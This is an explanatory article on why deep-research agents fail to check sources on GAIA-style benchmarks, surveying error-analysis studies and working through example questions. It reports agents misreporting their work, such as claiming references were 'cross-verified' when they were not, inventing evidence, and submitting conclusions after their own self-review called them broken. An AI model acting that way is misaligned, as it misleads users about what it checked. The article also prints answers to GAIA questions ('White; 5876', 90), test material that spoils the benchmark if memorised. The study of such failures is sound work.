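# How deep-research agents fail to check their sources on GAIA-style questions, and what reduces the failures

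## What GAIA asks, and how a deep-research agent answers

A deep-research agent is a language model that plans, searches the web, reads pages and uses other tools over many steps before it answers a question or writes a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one, and university groups have built open versions. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one question. During a run, the agent may read pages that are wrong, out of date or copied from one another, and the person who asked usually sees only the final answer or report.

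Researchers often test deep-research agents on questions with short answers. The agent has to work out each answer in several steps from web pages or files, and a program then compares it with a key. GAIA, short for General AI Assistants, is a widely used test of this kind, and a GAIA-style question is any question on the same pattern. These tests are easy to mark, but they don't show whether an agent checked its right answers or could have caught a wrong one by opening one more page.

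### The questions and the scoring

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) presented 466 questions in *GAIA* that they and paid annotators wrote by hand. They wanted tasks that people find simple in principle, though tedious, and that the AI systems of the day mostly failed. All the questions are in English, and some come with a file such as an image or a spreadsheet.

The authors sorted the questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools an annotator needed:

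- Level 1 (146 questions) takes at most one tool and roughly five steps.
- Level 2 (245 questions) takes between five and ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 (75 questions) may take any number of either.

These definitions are loose. One Level 1 question asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients from January to May 2018, "as listed on the NIH website" (the US National Institutes of Health). The answer is 90, and the annotator who wrote the question took eight steps to reach it.

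Questions at the harder levels require the agent to chain more facts together. One Level 2 question shows a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. A Level 3 question starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The agent must identify the one who appears smaller, find that person's astronaut group, and work out which member spent the least time in space, excluding those who never flew. It must then give that member's surname and time in space in minutes.

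Each question has only one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. A prompt tells the model to end with a line headed "FINAL ANSWER" and to leave out units, articles and abbreviations. The scoring program checks for a quasi-exact match, which means it removes differences of form before comparing the answer with the key. In one run reprinted in the GAIA paper, "Orange, White" counted as correct when the key had "orange, white". A number that is off by one earns no credit. This method, called final-answer scoring, marks only the submitted answer, not how the agent reached it.

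Mialon and colleagues released 166 questions with answers and annotations, and withheld the answers to the other 300 to run a leaderboard. (Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists 165 public questions, the count that later evaluations use.) The hosts of Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page put it behind a consent form to keep bots from scraping the questions. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 15% with plugins that the researchers picked by hand for each question. The top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated June 2026, scored 93.36% on the questions with withheld answers.

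A related benchmark, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions that describe a person, place or thing by several properties and ask the agent to identify it. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) explains that BrowseComp's designers made the answers hard to find but short and easy to verify.

### How the authors built the questions

Nearly every GAIA question has a source of truth, the page or file from which the question's writer took the fact. A few, such as logic puzzles, need no outside source. Mialon and colleagues wrote a first batch of questions themselves and gave it to the annotators as an example. They told annotators to start from a source such as Wikipedia or GitHub and, for the harder levels, to combine several. The answer had to fit in a few words, stay the same over time and appear nowhere on the internet in plain text. The acne question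 does not strictly meet the last requirement, because anyone who opens the trial's record can read the number there.

Many questions specify which source to use for the answer, often with a date. Web pages change, so a question is ambiguous if it doesn't specify the version of a page and the relevant detail has changed between versions. This is why the ice cream question refers to Wikipedia in 2020.

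Two new annotators independently answered each of 623 draft questions to find ambiguities that its author had missed. A draft passed if both gave the author's answer, or if one did and the other had simply made a mistake. Overall, 68% of the drafts passed, with the share falling from 75% at Level 1 to 47% at Level 3. The rest were repaired or removed. Writing and validating one question took about two hours of annotators' time.

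The human score comes from the same exercise. On the questions that passed, the new annotators answered correctly 92% of the time (94% at Level 1 and 87% at Level 3), taking about seven minutes on average for an easy question and eighteen for a hard one. A single search rarely finds the answer. When the team typed the questions into a search engine, the first page of results contained the answer for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and for none of the others.

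When three annotators all answer 90, the question very probably has only one reading. But all three were meant to consult the same source, so their agreement could not reveal an error in it. The procedure also misses some bad questions. The audit behind *GAIA-Verified*, a corrected edition of the public set, found 27 of the 165 tasks defective.

### One claim and its sources

The annotator who wrote the acne question listed these steps: search for the NIH site, open it, search there for "h pylori acne", select the clinical trials, click on the matching result, check that the date was January to May 2018, open the tabular view, scroll to "Actual Enrollment" and write down the number. Unlike the other steps, the date check isn't needed to get the answer, 90. Its only purpose is to confirm that the result is the right trial.

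A claim is a statement that may be true or false, and a source is any page or file that contains it. The primary source is the record, dataset or document where the fact first appeared, and a secondary source reports it from there. In the acne question, the claim is that the trial enrolled 90 people, and the primary source is the trial's entry in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of clinical trials. The entry appears to be number NCT03411733, from Sohag University.

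Secondary sources for that entry are easy to find. The software company Veeva republishes it as *Prevalence of H.Pylori in Patients With Acne Vulgaris Acne Vulgaris* and credits ClinicalTrials.gov for the data. The page gives the enrollment as "90 patients", although the 90 include a control group of healthy volunteers. A data service called AI Analytics has a copy under the same title that labels the figure "Target enrollment" and then marks it as actual. An agent that opened either page would get the right number but a slightly wrong description of it.

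The annotator's date check fails on the AI Analytics copy, which dates the study from March 2017 to March 2018, not "Jan-May 2018". The record was last updated on 2 May 2018, so the question's author may have mistaken the registration dates for the trial dates. An agent that applied the date condition strictly could reject the correct record, but ignoring dates would remove a safeguard against picking another study.

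Another study, *High levels of Helicobacter pylori antigens and antibodies in patients* (Saleh, Sedky and colleagues, 2020), compared 100 acne patients with 100 healthy volunteers. It used the same two kinds of test as the registered trial, one for antigens in stool and one for antibodies in blood. An agent that mistook this article for the trial's published results would answer 100 or 200. *Helicobacter pylori and acne vulgaris* (Afify, Saleh and Hussein, 2024) studied 45 patients and 45 controls. The total of 90 matches the key, but this is a coincidence, because recruitment ran from November 2021 to October 2022, years after the registered trial had ended.

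Cross-verification means checking a claim against at least one other source that did not take it from the first. None of these pages cross-verifies the registry's figure. The Veeva and AI Analytics pages took it from the registry, and nothing in the two journal articles indicates that they describe the same trial. The GAIA question is about what the NIH site lists, so the registry entry is enough to answer it, even if the figure there is a typing error. Someone who wanted to know how many people actually took part would also need an independent source, such as a report by the Sohag investigators from their own patient files.

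The trace is the step-by-step record of a run's searches, pages read and intermediate conclusions. The annotator's list of steps is a kind of trace, and without it no one could tell that a date check took place.

### The agent's loop

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the work of an agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. (They call an agent that hunts for a single fact a "deep search" agent and keep "deep research" for one that writes reports; the actions are the same for both.) At each step *t* the agent has a history

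*h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the question, the *o*'s are what the agent has observed so far and the *a*'s are its earlier actions. From this history it chooses the next action. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, the line or two of text that a search engine shows under a link. A fetch returns the text of one page. When the agent chooses to stop, it gives its answer together with the evidence it has gathered.

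That description leaves out the agent's own writing. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives a fuller list of actions: plan, search, read, analyse and synthesise. Searching and reading bring in outside evidence, while the other three produce what the paper terms internal research artifacts, such as plans and summaries. The agent keeps both in the same research state, which it uses to choose its next action and finally to write its report. A note that reads "enrollment: 90" can therefore stay in the state after the agent has left the page it came from. If the agent copied the number from the wrong study, later steps will build on it unless something prompts the agent to recheck the page.

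The table below shows how the whole loop might run on the acne question. The last column lists checks a careful researcher could make at each point.

| Step | What the agent does | Check it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Splits the task into finding the trial and reading off its enrollment | List the conditions the record has to meet: the site, the dates, an actual rather than a planned count |
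| Search | Sends a query and receives titles and snippets | Open the page before relying on a number in a snippet |
| Read | Opens a result, perhaps a copy of the record | Compare the trial and its dates with the question, and follow the link to the registry |
| Summarise | Writes "enrollment: 90" in its notes | Store the address and the exact wording next to the number |
| Stop | Judges that it has enough | Look for a second source, or for another trial that fits the description |
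| Answer | Submits 90 | Reread the question with the source open |

The basic loop doesn't require any of these checks. The software provides actions for searching, reading and stopping, but checking happens only if the model uses a search or a fetch for it. An agent can answer straight from the first snippet, and the software will accept that as a complete run.

The decision to stop carries the most weight, because it closes off every later chance to check. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes agents as continuing until they can write a report "with sufficient confidence". The confidence is usually the model's own estimate, and Allabadi and colleagues published pseudocode that makes plain what this can mean in practice. Their starting point was an open agent that sent one query, opened the top result and answered from that page alone, which left no room for a second source.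 Their improved version, ODR+, begins by having the model extract the names, dates, places and numbers in the question and turn them into sub-questions. It then works through the sub-questions in a loop:

1. It sends the sub-question to a search engine several times and keeps the pages that come up most often.
2. The model extracts from each page the facts that match the question's constraints.
3. The model reviews all findings so far and returns a proposed answer, a confidence rating, any new sub-questions and a recommendation on whether to continue.
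4. The loop ends if there is an answer with a rating other than "low", or if the model recommends stopping. It also ends when time, the permitted number of rounds or the list of sub-questions runs out.

ODR+ is a 2025 design and much weaker than current agents, but it is useful for seeing where a check could go. Allabadi and colleagues introduced the repeated query in step 1 because page rankings changed from one search to the next, and counting evens that out. This looks a little like a check, but a page that ranks first five times is still only one source, and its rank is no evidence that its contents are true. In step 4, a middling rating is enough to end the search, even if sub-questions that might have shown the answer to be wrong are still in the queue. The loop doesn't require the agent to find a second source for the answer or revisit the first.

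Yu and colleagues count it as an error when an agent relies on snippets without opening the page, or stops before the evidence is complete, even if its answer is correct.

### Two limits that the authors admit

Mialon and colleagues say that GAIA does not evaluate the reasoning trace, because several paths can lead to the correct answer and they saw no simple way to grade them. They suggested that people or models might judge the traces in future work. Leaderboard submissions must include an answer, but the reasoning trace is optional.

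A GAIA score does not depend on the reasoning behind an answer, and readers can inspect that reasoning only if the developer submits it. This fits poorly with the GAIA paper's argument that the benchmark resists memorisation partly because anyone can inspect the reasoning. In the paper's own results, GPT-4 without any tools solved some questions for which the annotators had needed a web browser. The paper attributes this mostly to GPT-4 having memorised facts required along the way. Those answers earned full marks although the model had opened no source.

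In one of the reprinted runs, GPT-4 with web browsing answered a question correctly after a single query. The question was in which city certain Vietnamese specimens, described by Kuznetzov in a 2010 paper by Nedoshivina, ended up. The model found a catalogue by Nedoshivina whose title places the specimens in the Zoological Institute, St. Petersburg, and answered "Saint Petersburg". The title was good evidence, but the score would have been the same if the model had taken the city from an anonymous forum post or guessed it because Kuznetzov is a Russian name.

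The other limit is that some GAIA questions carry so much detail that they sound unnatural. Mialon and colleagues say the detail is there to leave only one correct answer. A real user would ask something vaguer, such as "How many people took part in the study on *H. pylori* and acne?" The answer could then come from the registered trial (90 participants), the article by Saleh and colleagues (200) or the one by Afify and colleagues (90). Mialon and colleagues think a useful assistant would cite its sources or keep the most trustworthy one, but they left both behaviours out of GAIA because they considered them hard to evaluate factually. The acne question includes the words "as listed on the NIH website", so the agent doesn't have to choose between sources.

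## Where failed runs go wrong

The trace of a failed run usually shows whether the agent missed the right page, misread it, or found it but relied on another, which can't be determined from the wrong answer alone. Since 2025, several groups have gone through traces step by step and categorized the mistakes, some by hand and others with a language model doing most of the reading. Their percentages are not comparable, but a few mistakes appear in nearly all of the studies.

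### Failed runs on short-answer questions

Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, tested Cognitive Kernel-Pro, an open-source agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They gave it 90 questions from WebAggregatorQA, a benchmark that requires agents to combine information from several websites. The agent took 33 steps on average and 156 in its longest run. About 46 of the 90 runs failed.

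WebAggregatorQA includes a record of how a person solved each question. Two research staff members independently compared each failed run with that record and listed the agent's "error points", specific mistakes such as missing a key piece of evidence or misreading an instruction. The merged lists contained 555 error points, or about twelve per failed run. Wan and colleagues sorted them into five classes and thirteen sub-classes, which their answer-checking agent, DeepVerifier, later used as a checklist.

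The largest class of error points involved finding sources, where the most common mistakes were consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches. Reasoning errors came next and included premature conclusions, misinterpretations, and invented or overconfident claims. The rest were misunderstanding the problem, faulty actions (such as using the wrong tool), and running out of steps.

On average, 63.0% of the error points that one annotator listed also appeared on the other's list. Wan and colleagues call this relatively high, but they kept every point that only one annotator had noticed. If the two lists were equally long, each had about 405 points and they shared about 255, so about 300 of the 555 distinct points came from only one annotator. The 63% also measures agreement only on which errors occurred, not on how to classify them. The written instructions may have skewed the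 results toward source problems, because finding sources came first among the differences to look for. Annotators were also told to use the human solution as the ground truth, so an agent could be given error points for taking a different but reasonable route. The finding that source problems were common is probably still correct, but the exact count is unreliable.

Sashank (2025), in *Why Deep Research Agents Fail*, reports a similar exercise on GAIA itself. The post comes from Atla, a company that sells tools for finding errors in agents, and it invites readers to book a demo. Atla ran Open Deep Research, an agent from Hugging Face's smolagents library, on text-only Level 1 questions. It failed about 40% of them. (The top entry on GAIA's leaderboard in June 2026 got fewer than 7% wrong across all three levels, so today's agents may fail for other reasons.)

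Annotators labelled each step in the failed runs that contained an error. Planning errors were the most common, especially skipped actions, such as not scrolling down to the part of a page that held the information. Reasoning errors were next most common, including faulty logic, invented information and hasty conclusions about what a page contained. Open Deep Research divides its work among several agents, so one agent can also pass wrong information to another. About 10% of the labels were "other".

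The annotators also marked the step after which each run could no longer recover. They usually chose exactly the same step, and their agreement reached 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha measures something different from Wan and colleagues' 63%, but it makes sense that people would agree more readily on the mistake a run couldn't recover from than on a full list of its mistakes.

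In an error analysis that appeared at a 2026 ICML workshop, Yu and colleagues labelled successful runs as well as failed ones. They ran GPT-5-mini and the open model MiroThinker-30B on 103 text-only GAIA questions, using the same agent software with only a search tool and a fetch tool. People drew up the error categories from sample traces, and GPT-5 applied them to all the traces.

| Label given to the run | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
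|---|---|---|
| No error | 64 | 53 |
| Stopped before it had enough evidence | 12 | 41 |
| Ignored useful evidence it had retrieved | 12 | 1 |
| Kept following irrelevant leads | 7 | 1 |
| Relied on snippets without opening pages | 5 | 4 |
| Sent vague or repetitive queries | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5-mini mostly failed by stopping too early. MiroThinker searched longer but more often overlooked what it had found. On BrowseComp, however, poor queries were the most common error for both models, so a developer who saw only one of these results could easily fix the wrong problem.

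Some runs that GPT-5 marked as faulty still produced correct answers. GPT-5-mini answered 58 of the GAIA questions correctly but had only 53 runs without an error, so at least five correct answers came from faulty runs. The gap was wider on XBench-DS, a Chinese search benchmark, where GPT-5-mini answered 41 of 100 questions correctly with only 19 error-free runs. GPT-5 labelled 75 of the 100 runs as stopping too early. Either GPT-5-mini often guessed correctly from little evidence or GPT-5 was too strict about how much evidence was enough.

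Technical faults explain much less. Yu and colleagues found them in 72% of MiroThinker's steps on GAIA, most often because it had picked the wrong tool, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps had a technical fault, but it answered 17% of the questions correctly. Agents can often recover from a failed command by trying another.

In the largest of these studies, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks from GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp, for a total of 2,790 runs. They divided each run into spans, stretches of work with a single local aim such as checking a date. Two language models flagged spans that might contain errors, and two human experts checked these against the full trace. A span counted as an error only if the agent made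 or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the path to its answer. Failed searches and abandoned guesses did not count.

By this standard, 67.7% of all runs contained an error, as did 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. Gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but runs with rarer errors, such as a missed check or anchoring on an early candidate, were more likely to fail.

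Wang and colleagues also complicate the finding that source problems dominate. Searching takes up much of a run, so many errors occur there even if each search is fairly unlikely to go wrong. After they adjusted for how often each kind of work occurred, retrieval had a relatively low error rate, while choosing between candidates and writing the final answer had much higher ones. On GAIA in particular, more of the first errors came after the agent had collected its information. Better search would help with many of the mistakes that Wan and colleagues counted, but not with those where the agent finds the right page and misinterprets it.

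### Failures in reports and longer studies

A report can show more of how an agent used its sources than a one-number answer can. OPPO, a Chinese electronics company, built FINDER, a test for agents that write reports. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe its 100 research tasks and 419 checklist items, which set out what a good report must contain, in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* They collected about 1,000 reports from commercial and open agents, then used five language models and a group of human experts to develop DEFT, a list of 14 kinds of failure, from these reports.

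The most common failure was fabrication, in which the agent invents methods, data or cases that sound professional. It made up 18.95% of all recorded failures. Gathering too little outside information made up 16.30%, and verification failure, in which the agent did not check its sources or cross-check its data before writing, made up 8.72%. These are shares of recorded failures, and one report can have several, so the last figure does not mean that agents properly checked 91% of their reports.

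In one DEFT case, the user asked for a survey of original research papers on AI-assisted psychotherapy, excluding reviews. The agent produced a report with 24 references and stated that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements". However, several of the links were dead, and at least one of the real references was a review or commentary article.

FINDER also scores citations by having Gemini 2.5 Flash extract each statement with its link and judge whether the linked page supports it. On average, the linked pages supported 66% of cited statements from OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 57% from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 5% from Perplexity Deep Research. The number of supported citations per report ranged from about 77 for o3 to fewer than two for the open agent WebThinker.

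Yu and colleagues also examined report writing, testing two agent frameworks on 100 tasks. One of their failure categories covers both ignoring contradictions and relying too heavily on early or prominent sources. Using GPT-5 to classify the reports, they found this failure in 10 reports from one framework and 23 from the other. Of those 23 reports, 18 also contained claims that the retrieved evidence did not support.

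A mistake early in a run can also cause later ones. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, built a benchmark called DeepHalluBench to trace this in six agents. They linked two errors when the later one followed from an earlier false claim or was an action based on one. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that started such a chain occurred in the first third of the run. But few planned actions rested on an earlier false claim, at most 1.8% in any of the five agents whose plans were visible.

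The agents also used less of the material they retrieved late in a run, even when it was more relevant to the question, and they tended to overlook evidence that appeared only a few times. When Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and compared small and large groups that were about equally relevant, the agents left 84% of the small groups unused, compared with 74% of the large ones. Agents may therefore miss a correct figure that appears on a single page and use a wrong one that many pages repeat. However, the benchmark is a stress test. Of its 100 questions, 75 were chosen because they had led two other agents into many errors, and the other 25 were altered so that they had no answer, so error rates will be lower on ordinary questions.

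*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much longer tasks. The agents had to search the literature on a scientific question, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and then review their own work. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted 100 tasks each. The models included recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A judging agent checked the logs, code, data and reports for 45 patterns of failure and recorded 12,712 instances, about 16 per run.

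In the most common pattern, which appeared in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work and then submitted the conclusion unchanged. One agent compared a simple model for forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems with a neural network baseline, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The neural network had barely learned anything, which made the comparison meaningless. In its self-review, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure, although a one-line change would have fixed the problem.

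The 82.5% figure is uncertain and may not apply to GAIA runs. On a sample of 50 runs, the judging agent agreed well with human experts overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this pattern belongs to a group that Fei and colleagues treat as less certain because spotting it takes more judgment. The tasks also required a self-review, which GAIA runs don't include, and which prompts an agent to write down flaws it might otherwise never mention. The study does show that asking an agent to review its work achieves little if the software then lets it submit the same conclusion, because, as Fei and colleagues point out, the software treats the review as just more text.

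The strongest systems invented much less evidence overall, and the number of runs with invented sources ranged from 13 to 61 per 100 across the eight systems. But claims that went beyond what the agent had done or found were almost equally common in all eight.

### Why the percentages do not line up

The studies set different tasks and counted different things, so their figures on verification (8.72% and 82.5%) cannot be compared directly.

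| Study | Task | What it counted | Main figure or finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Short-answer questions | Individual mistakes in failed runs | Finding sources was the largest class of 555 |
| Sashank | GAIA Level 1, text only | Steps with an error in failed runs | Planning errors were the most common |
| Yu and colleagues | GAIA, text only | One label per run, failed or not | 12 and 41 of 103 runs stopped too early |
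| Wang and colleagues | Short-answer questions | Runs with at least one harmful error | 67.7% of runs |
| Zhang and colleagues (DEFT) | Reports | Shares of all recorded failures | Verification failure: 8.72% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Reports and short answers | Errors that started a chain | Over 57% came early in two agents |
| Fei and colleagues | Whole research projects | Runs that showed a given pattern | Flaw noted, conclusion unchanged: 82.5% |

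The figure for a problem can change more than tenfold depending on whether it is given as a share of runs or of all recorded failures. Fei and colleagues found contradictory evidence left unaddressed in 486 of 800 runs, which is 60.8% of the runs but only 3.8% of the 12,712 recorded failures. DEFT reports shares of failures, and by that measure the problem looks smaller than DEFT's verification failures, even though it affects most runs.

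The studies also classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose an agent sees "90 patients" in a search snippet for the acne question and submits 90 without opening the page. Yu and colleagues would call this relying on snippets. Atla's annotators would probably call it a skipped action, which is a type of planning error. Wan and colleagues might record a poor source, a premature conclusion or both, and under DEFT it would be a verification failure. Nobody has applied all of these schemes to the same set of runs, so one study's shares cannot be converted into another's.

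### Four failures that recur

Agents repeatedly fail in four ways: they find no adequate source, trust a single source, ignore a conflict they have seen, or misread a good source. These failures need different remedies, but they can be hard to tell apart on GAIA because each may end in a short, confident answer.

An agent may never reach a page that could answer the question. One task in FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, an undated post by a company that tests such agents, was to find the original source of a claim in the magazine SecurityWeek that the United States needed over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. The article credited a site called CyberSeek. OpenAI's agent could not read CyberSeek's interactive map, gave up and named the wrong source. Perplexity's agent kept going and traced the claim to job-postings data from the company Lightcast. But when asked for excess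 deaths in the UK, Perplexity's agent ran essentially the same search six times and never switched to a ready-made dataset.

On GAIA, this failure produces either an admission that the agent found no answer or a guess. Only a correct answer earns credit, so an agent scores at least as well by guessing as by admitting defeat. On the acne question, an agent that could not load the registry might submit 100, the number of patients in the article by Saleh and colleagues, because that was the closest study it could open. The trace would show failed fetches or repeated queries before the answer. Some agents rarely admit defeat. Zhan and colleagues' test included 25 questions where the correct response was to say that there was no answer, and Gemini's agent got none of them right in two attempts. Salesforce's open-source agent correctly declined 20 of the 25, but it answered none of the 25 solvable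 short-answer questions.

A different agent finds a page with an answer and stops searching. In one DEFT case, o3 Deep Research wrote a report on contactless sensing and repeatedly cited a third-party website, fmuser.org, for facts about Apple's Face ID when it could have used Apple's own security paper. You can't detect this kind of error from a GAIA answer if the page happens to be right, as with Veeva's copy of the trial record. On the ice cream question, however, an agent that relies on today's Wikipedia article could submit a precise figure that was not there in 2020, and the answer would be wrong even though it matched its source. In the trace, a reader would see one relevant page, followed almost at once by the final answer.

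Sometimes the agent finds conflicting evidence but doesn't use it. Another DEFT case involves a report on the market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which electric trains draw current from overhead lines. Gemini's agent assumed that the strips on metro trains are replaced about six times a year, a figure it took from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. It also cited a 2023 paper about strip wear on a metro line in Guangzhou but did not use it to revise the assumption.

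A GAIA answer contains only one value, so it cannot show that the agent saw another. An agent working on the acne question might open both the registry entry (90 participants) and the article by Saleh and colleagues (100 patients), then submit 100 without explanation. The trace would contain both numbers but no step that chose between them. A reader could not be sure that the model had detected the conflict, since it might have overlooked one of the pages. If its notes mention the discrepancy, the model clearly detected it and submitted an answer anyway.

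Finally, the agent may open the right page and take the wrong answer from it. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that many first errors on GAIA come after the agent has gathered its information. The mistake is often small, such as taking a number from the neighbouring row or giving it in the wrong unit. On the astronaut question, an agent could identify the right person but give the time in space in hours when the question asks for minutes. On the acne question, it could subtract the healthy volunteers from the 90 participants, although the question asks for the enrollment as the registry lists it. Looking for another source would help little in either case, because the agent already has the right page. It would need to reread the question with that page still open.

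## Deciding which claims to check and which source settles them

An agent has to identify which claim it is checking before it can reread the right page. A GAIA-style question may be only a sentence or two long, but its answer usually depends on several claims, and each may need a different source.

The Level 3 question about two astronauts is convenient to analyze because Mialon and colleagues printed its answer, "White; 5876", in the GAIA paper. The astronauts are pictured in the 21 January 2006 image from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day, a website that posts one space image a day. The question takes the astronaut who appears smaller and compares how much time the members of that astronaut's group had spent in space as of August 2023, counting only those who had flown.

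### Eight links in one question

To reach the answer, an agent has to establish:

1. which picture NASA posted on that date, and who is in it
2. which of the two astronauts appears smaller
3. which astronaut group that person joined
4. who else was in the group
5. which members never went to space
6. how long each of the others spent there
7. whether any of those totals changed before August 2023
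8. how many minutes the shortest total comes to

An error at one link usually carries through to the later ones. If an agent gets each link right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all eight links right in only 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of its runs. Its score should be somewhat higher, because a few of the possible errors don't change the answer.

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) measured how much accuracy falls when questions require more steps. Its questions describe something without naming it, such as a mountain or a company, and ask for a calculation from its published figures. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 18.8% when a question required one identification and one figure, 11.1% with one identification and two figures, and 7.4% with at least two of each. The scores are low partly because Lee and colleagues removed questions that another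 model could usually solve. The models also appear to have answered from memory, without a browser.

The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the right thing 86% of the time but gave the right answer only 20% of the time. Wrong or approximate figures caused 39% to 64% of failures, depending on the model, while confirmed calculation errors never caused more than 20%. An agent with a browser should do better because it can look the figures up, but only if it does so instead of relying on the figures it remembers.

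### Confirming the links

The page for 21 January 2006 settles the first two links. In *Apollo 12*, Nemiroff and Bonnell (2006) explain that Charles "Pete" Conrad photographed Alan Bean on the Moon in November 1969, and that Bean's helmet reflects Conrad and the lunar horizon. The smaller astronaut is therefore Conrad. Another caption, NASA's *Bean Walks on the Moon*, identifies the reflection the same way. An agent that can read images should also look at the picture, because the question depends on size and the caption doesn't mention it.

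An agent could easily choose Bean by mistake, because he fills most of the frame. He joined NASA in 1963 with the third group of astronauts. Of the group's members who flew, William Anders spent the least time in space, about 8,820 minutes on Apollo 8. An agent that started from Bean could do every later step correctly and still submit Anders, the wrong answer.

Conrad belonged to the second group. NASA's account of the group's selection in 1962 lists nine people: Neil Armstrong, Frank Borman, Conrad, James Lovell, James McDivitt, Elliot See, Thomas Stafford, Edward White and John Young. *First (and Last) Among Equals* (2012), from the spaceflight news site AmericaSpace, lists the same nine. See died in a plane crash in 1966 before flying in space, which leaves eight.

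The agent needs an exact figure for only one of the eight totals, White's, because a few facts show that it is the smallest. According to AmericaSpace, two-thirds of the group, or six people, at least orbited the Moon, and the shortest Apollo flight to do so took just over six days. The three who did not go were See, White and McDivitt. White's only spaceflight was Gemini 4, as NASA's *Edward Higgins White, II* confirms, and it lasted about four days. McDivitt commanded that flight and later Apollo 9, so his total must be larger than White's.

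The cut-off date needs no search either. White died in the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967, so his total could not grow after that, and nobody else's could shrink. (Some biographies list Apollo 1 among his missions, but the fire broke out during a test on the launch pad and adds no time in space.)

For the exact time, NASA's *Gemini IV* gives a duration of 97 hours, 56 minutes and 12 seconds. The conversion is

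97 × 60 + 56 = 5,876 minutes,

with 12 seconds left over, which round down. The page also gives the launch as 10:15:59 a.m. on 3 June 1965 and the landing as 12:12:11 p.m. on 7 June, both in Eastern time. The difference is four days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 12 seconds, the same as the stated duration. This would expose a typing error in any one of the three figures, although all of them come from NASA.

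The table shows what a mistake at each link would do to the answer.

| Link | Correct result | Possible mistake | Answer it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Conrad and Bean | Using another day's picture | A guess, or an unrelated astronaut |
| Smaller figure | Conrad | Choosing Bean | Anders; about 8,820 |
| Group | Second group, 1962 | Placing Conrad in the first group | Carpenter; about 296 |
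| Members | Nine people | Using a list of Apollo crews, which omits White | Armstrong; over 12,000 |
| Never flew | See | Leaving See in | See; 0 |
| Time in space | 97 h 56 min 12 s | Using "four days" | White; 5,760 |
| Cut-off date | No effect | Ignoring the date | White; 5,876 |
| Conversion | 5,876 minutes | Reading 97:56 as 97.56 hours | White; 5,854 |

The first five mistakes lead to the wrong person or a guess, so a reader with the answer key would usually see at once that something had gone wrong early. The mistakes in the duration and the conversion are harder to spot because the name is right and the number looks plausible.

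An agent that finds the right answer might still be marked wrong, however many sources it checks. The question requires a comma as the thousands separator, but the printed key has none. Hugging Face's scoring code for GAIA includes a function that splits text at commas and semicolons. It would split "White; 5,876" into three pieces and the key into two, so a program that compared them piece by piece would mark the properly formatted answer wrong.

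### When the question specifies a source

When a question specifies its source, checking a second one can introduce errors. The astronaut question asks about NASA's picture for 21 January 2006, so NASA's calendar determines which picture that is. The Russian astronomy site Astronet republishes the series, but Astronet's *Apollo 12* (2006) dates that photograph 20 January. For 21 January, Astronet's *Astronomy Picture of the Day* (2006) has an image of bacteria that can survive extreme radiation, titled "Candidate Astronauts". An agent that found Astronet first would start from a picture with no people in it. One that gave both sites equal weight would be unable to choose between the two pictures, even though the question specifies NASA's.

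The ice cream question goes further, since it asks for the US butterfat standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. Wikipedia therefore settles the answer, even though the federal regulation would normally be the best source for a federal standard. If Wikipedia had the wrong percentage in 2020, an agent that relied on the regulation would get the question wrong. The agent should check that it has the right version of the article and has read the number correctly. Because the article may have changed during 2020, a careful agent would open the first and last versions from that year. If both give the same percentage, it probably doesn't matter which version the annotator used.

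Earlier versions of a Wikipedia article are fairly easy to find, because the article's "View history" link leads to them and each one is dated. A copy of GAIA's public questions on Hugging Face includes the annotators' steps, and several annotators used that link. For a question set in May 2023 about bottle deposits, the annotator opened the last version of the article from that month. For another question, about citations in the articles on each day of August, the annotator opened the last version of each article from before July 2023.

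Other websites rarely publish their old versions. The Internet Archive stores dated copies of many pages, and one GAIA question leads the agent to a copy from 9 June 2023. But the archive saves a page only on certain days, so an agent has to check the date of the copy it receives, which may be months away from the date it requested.

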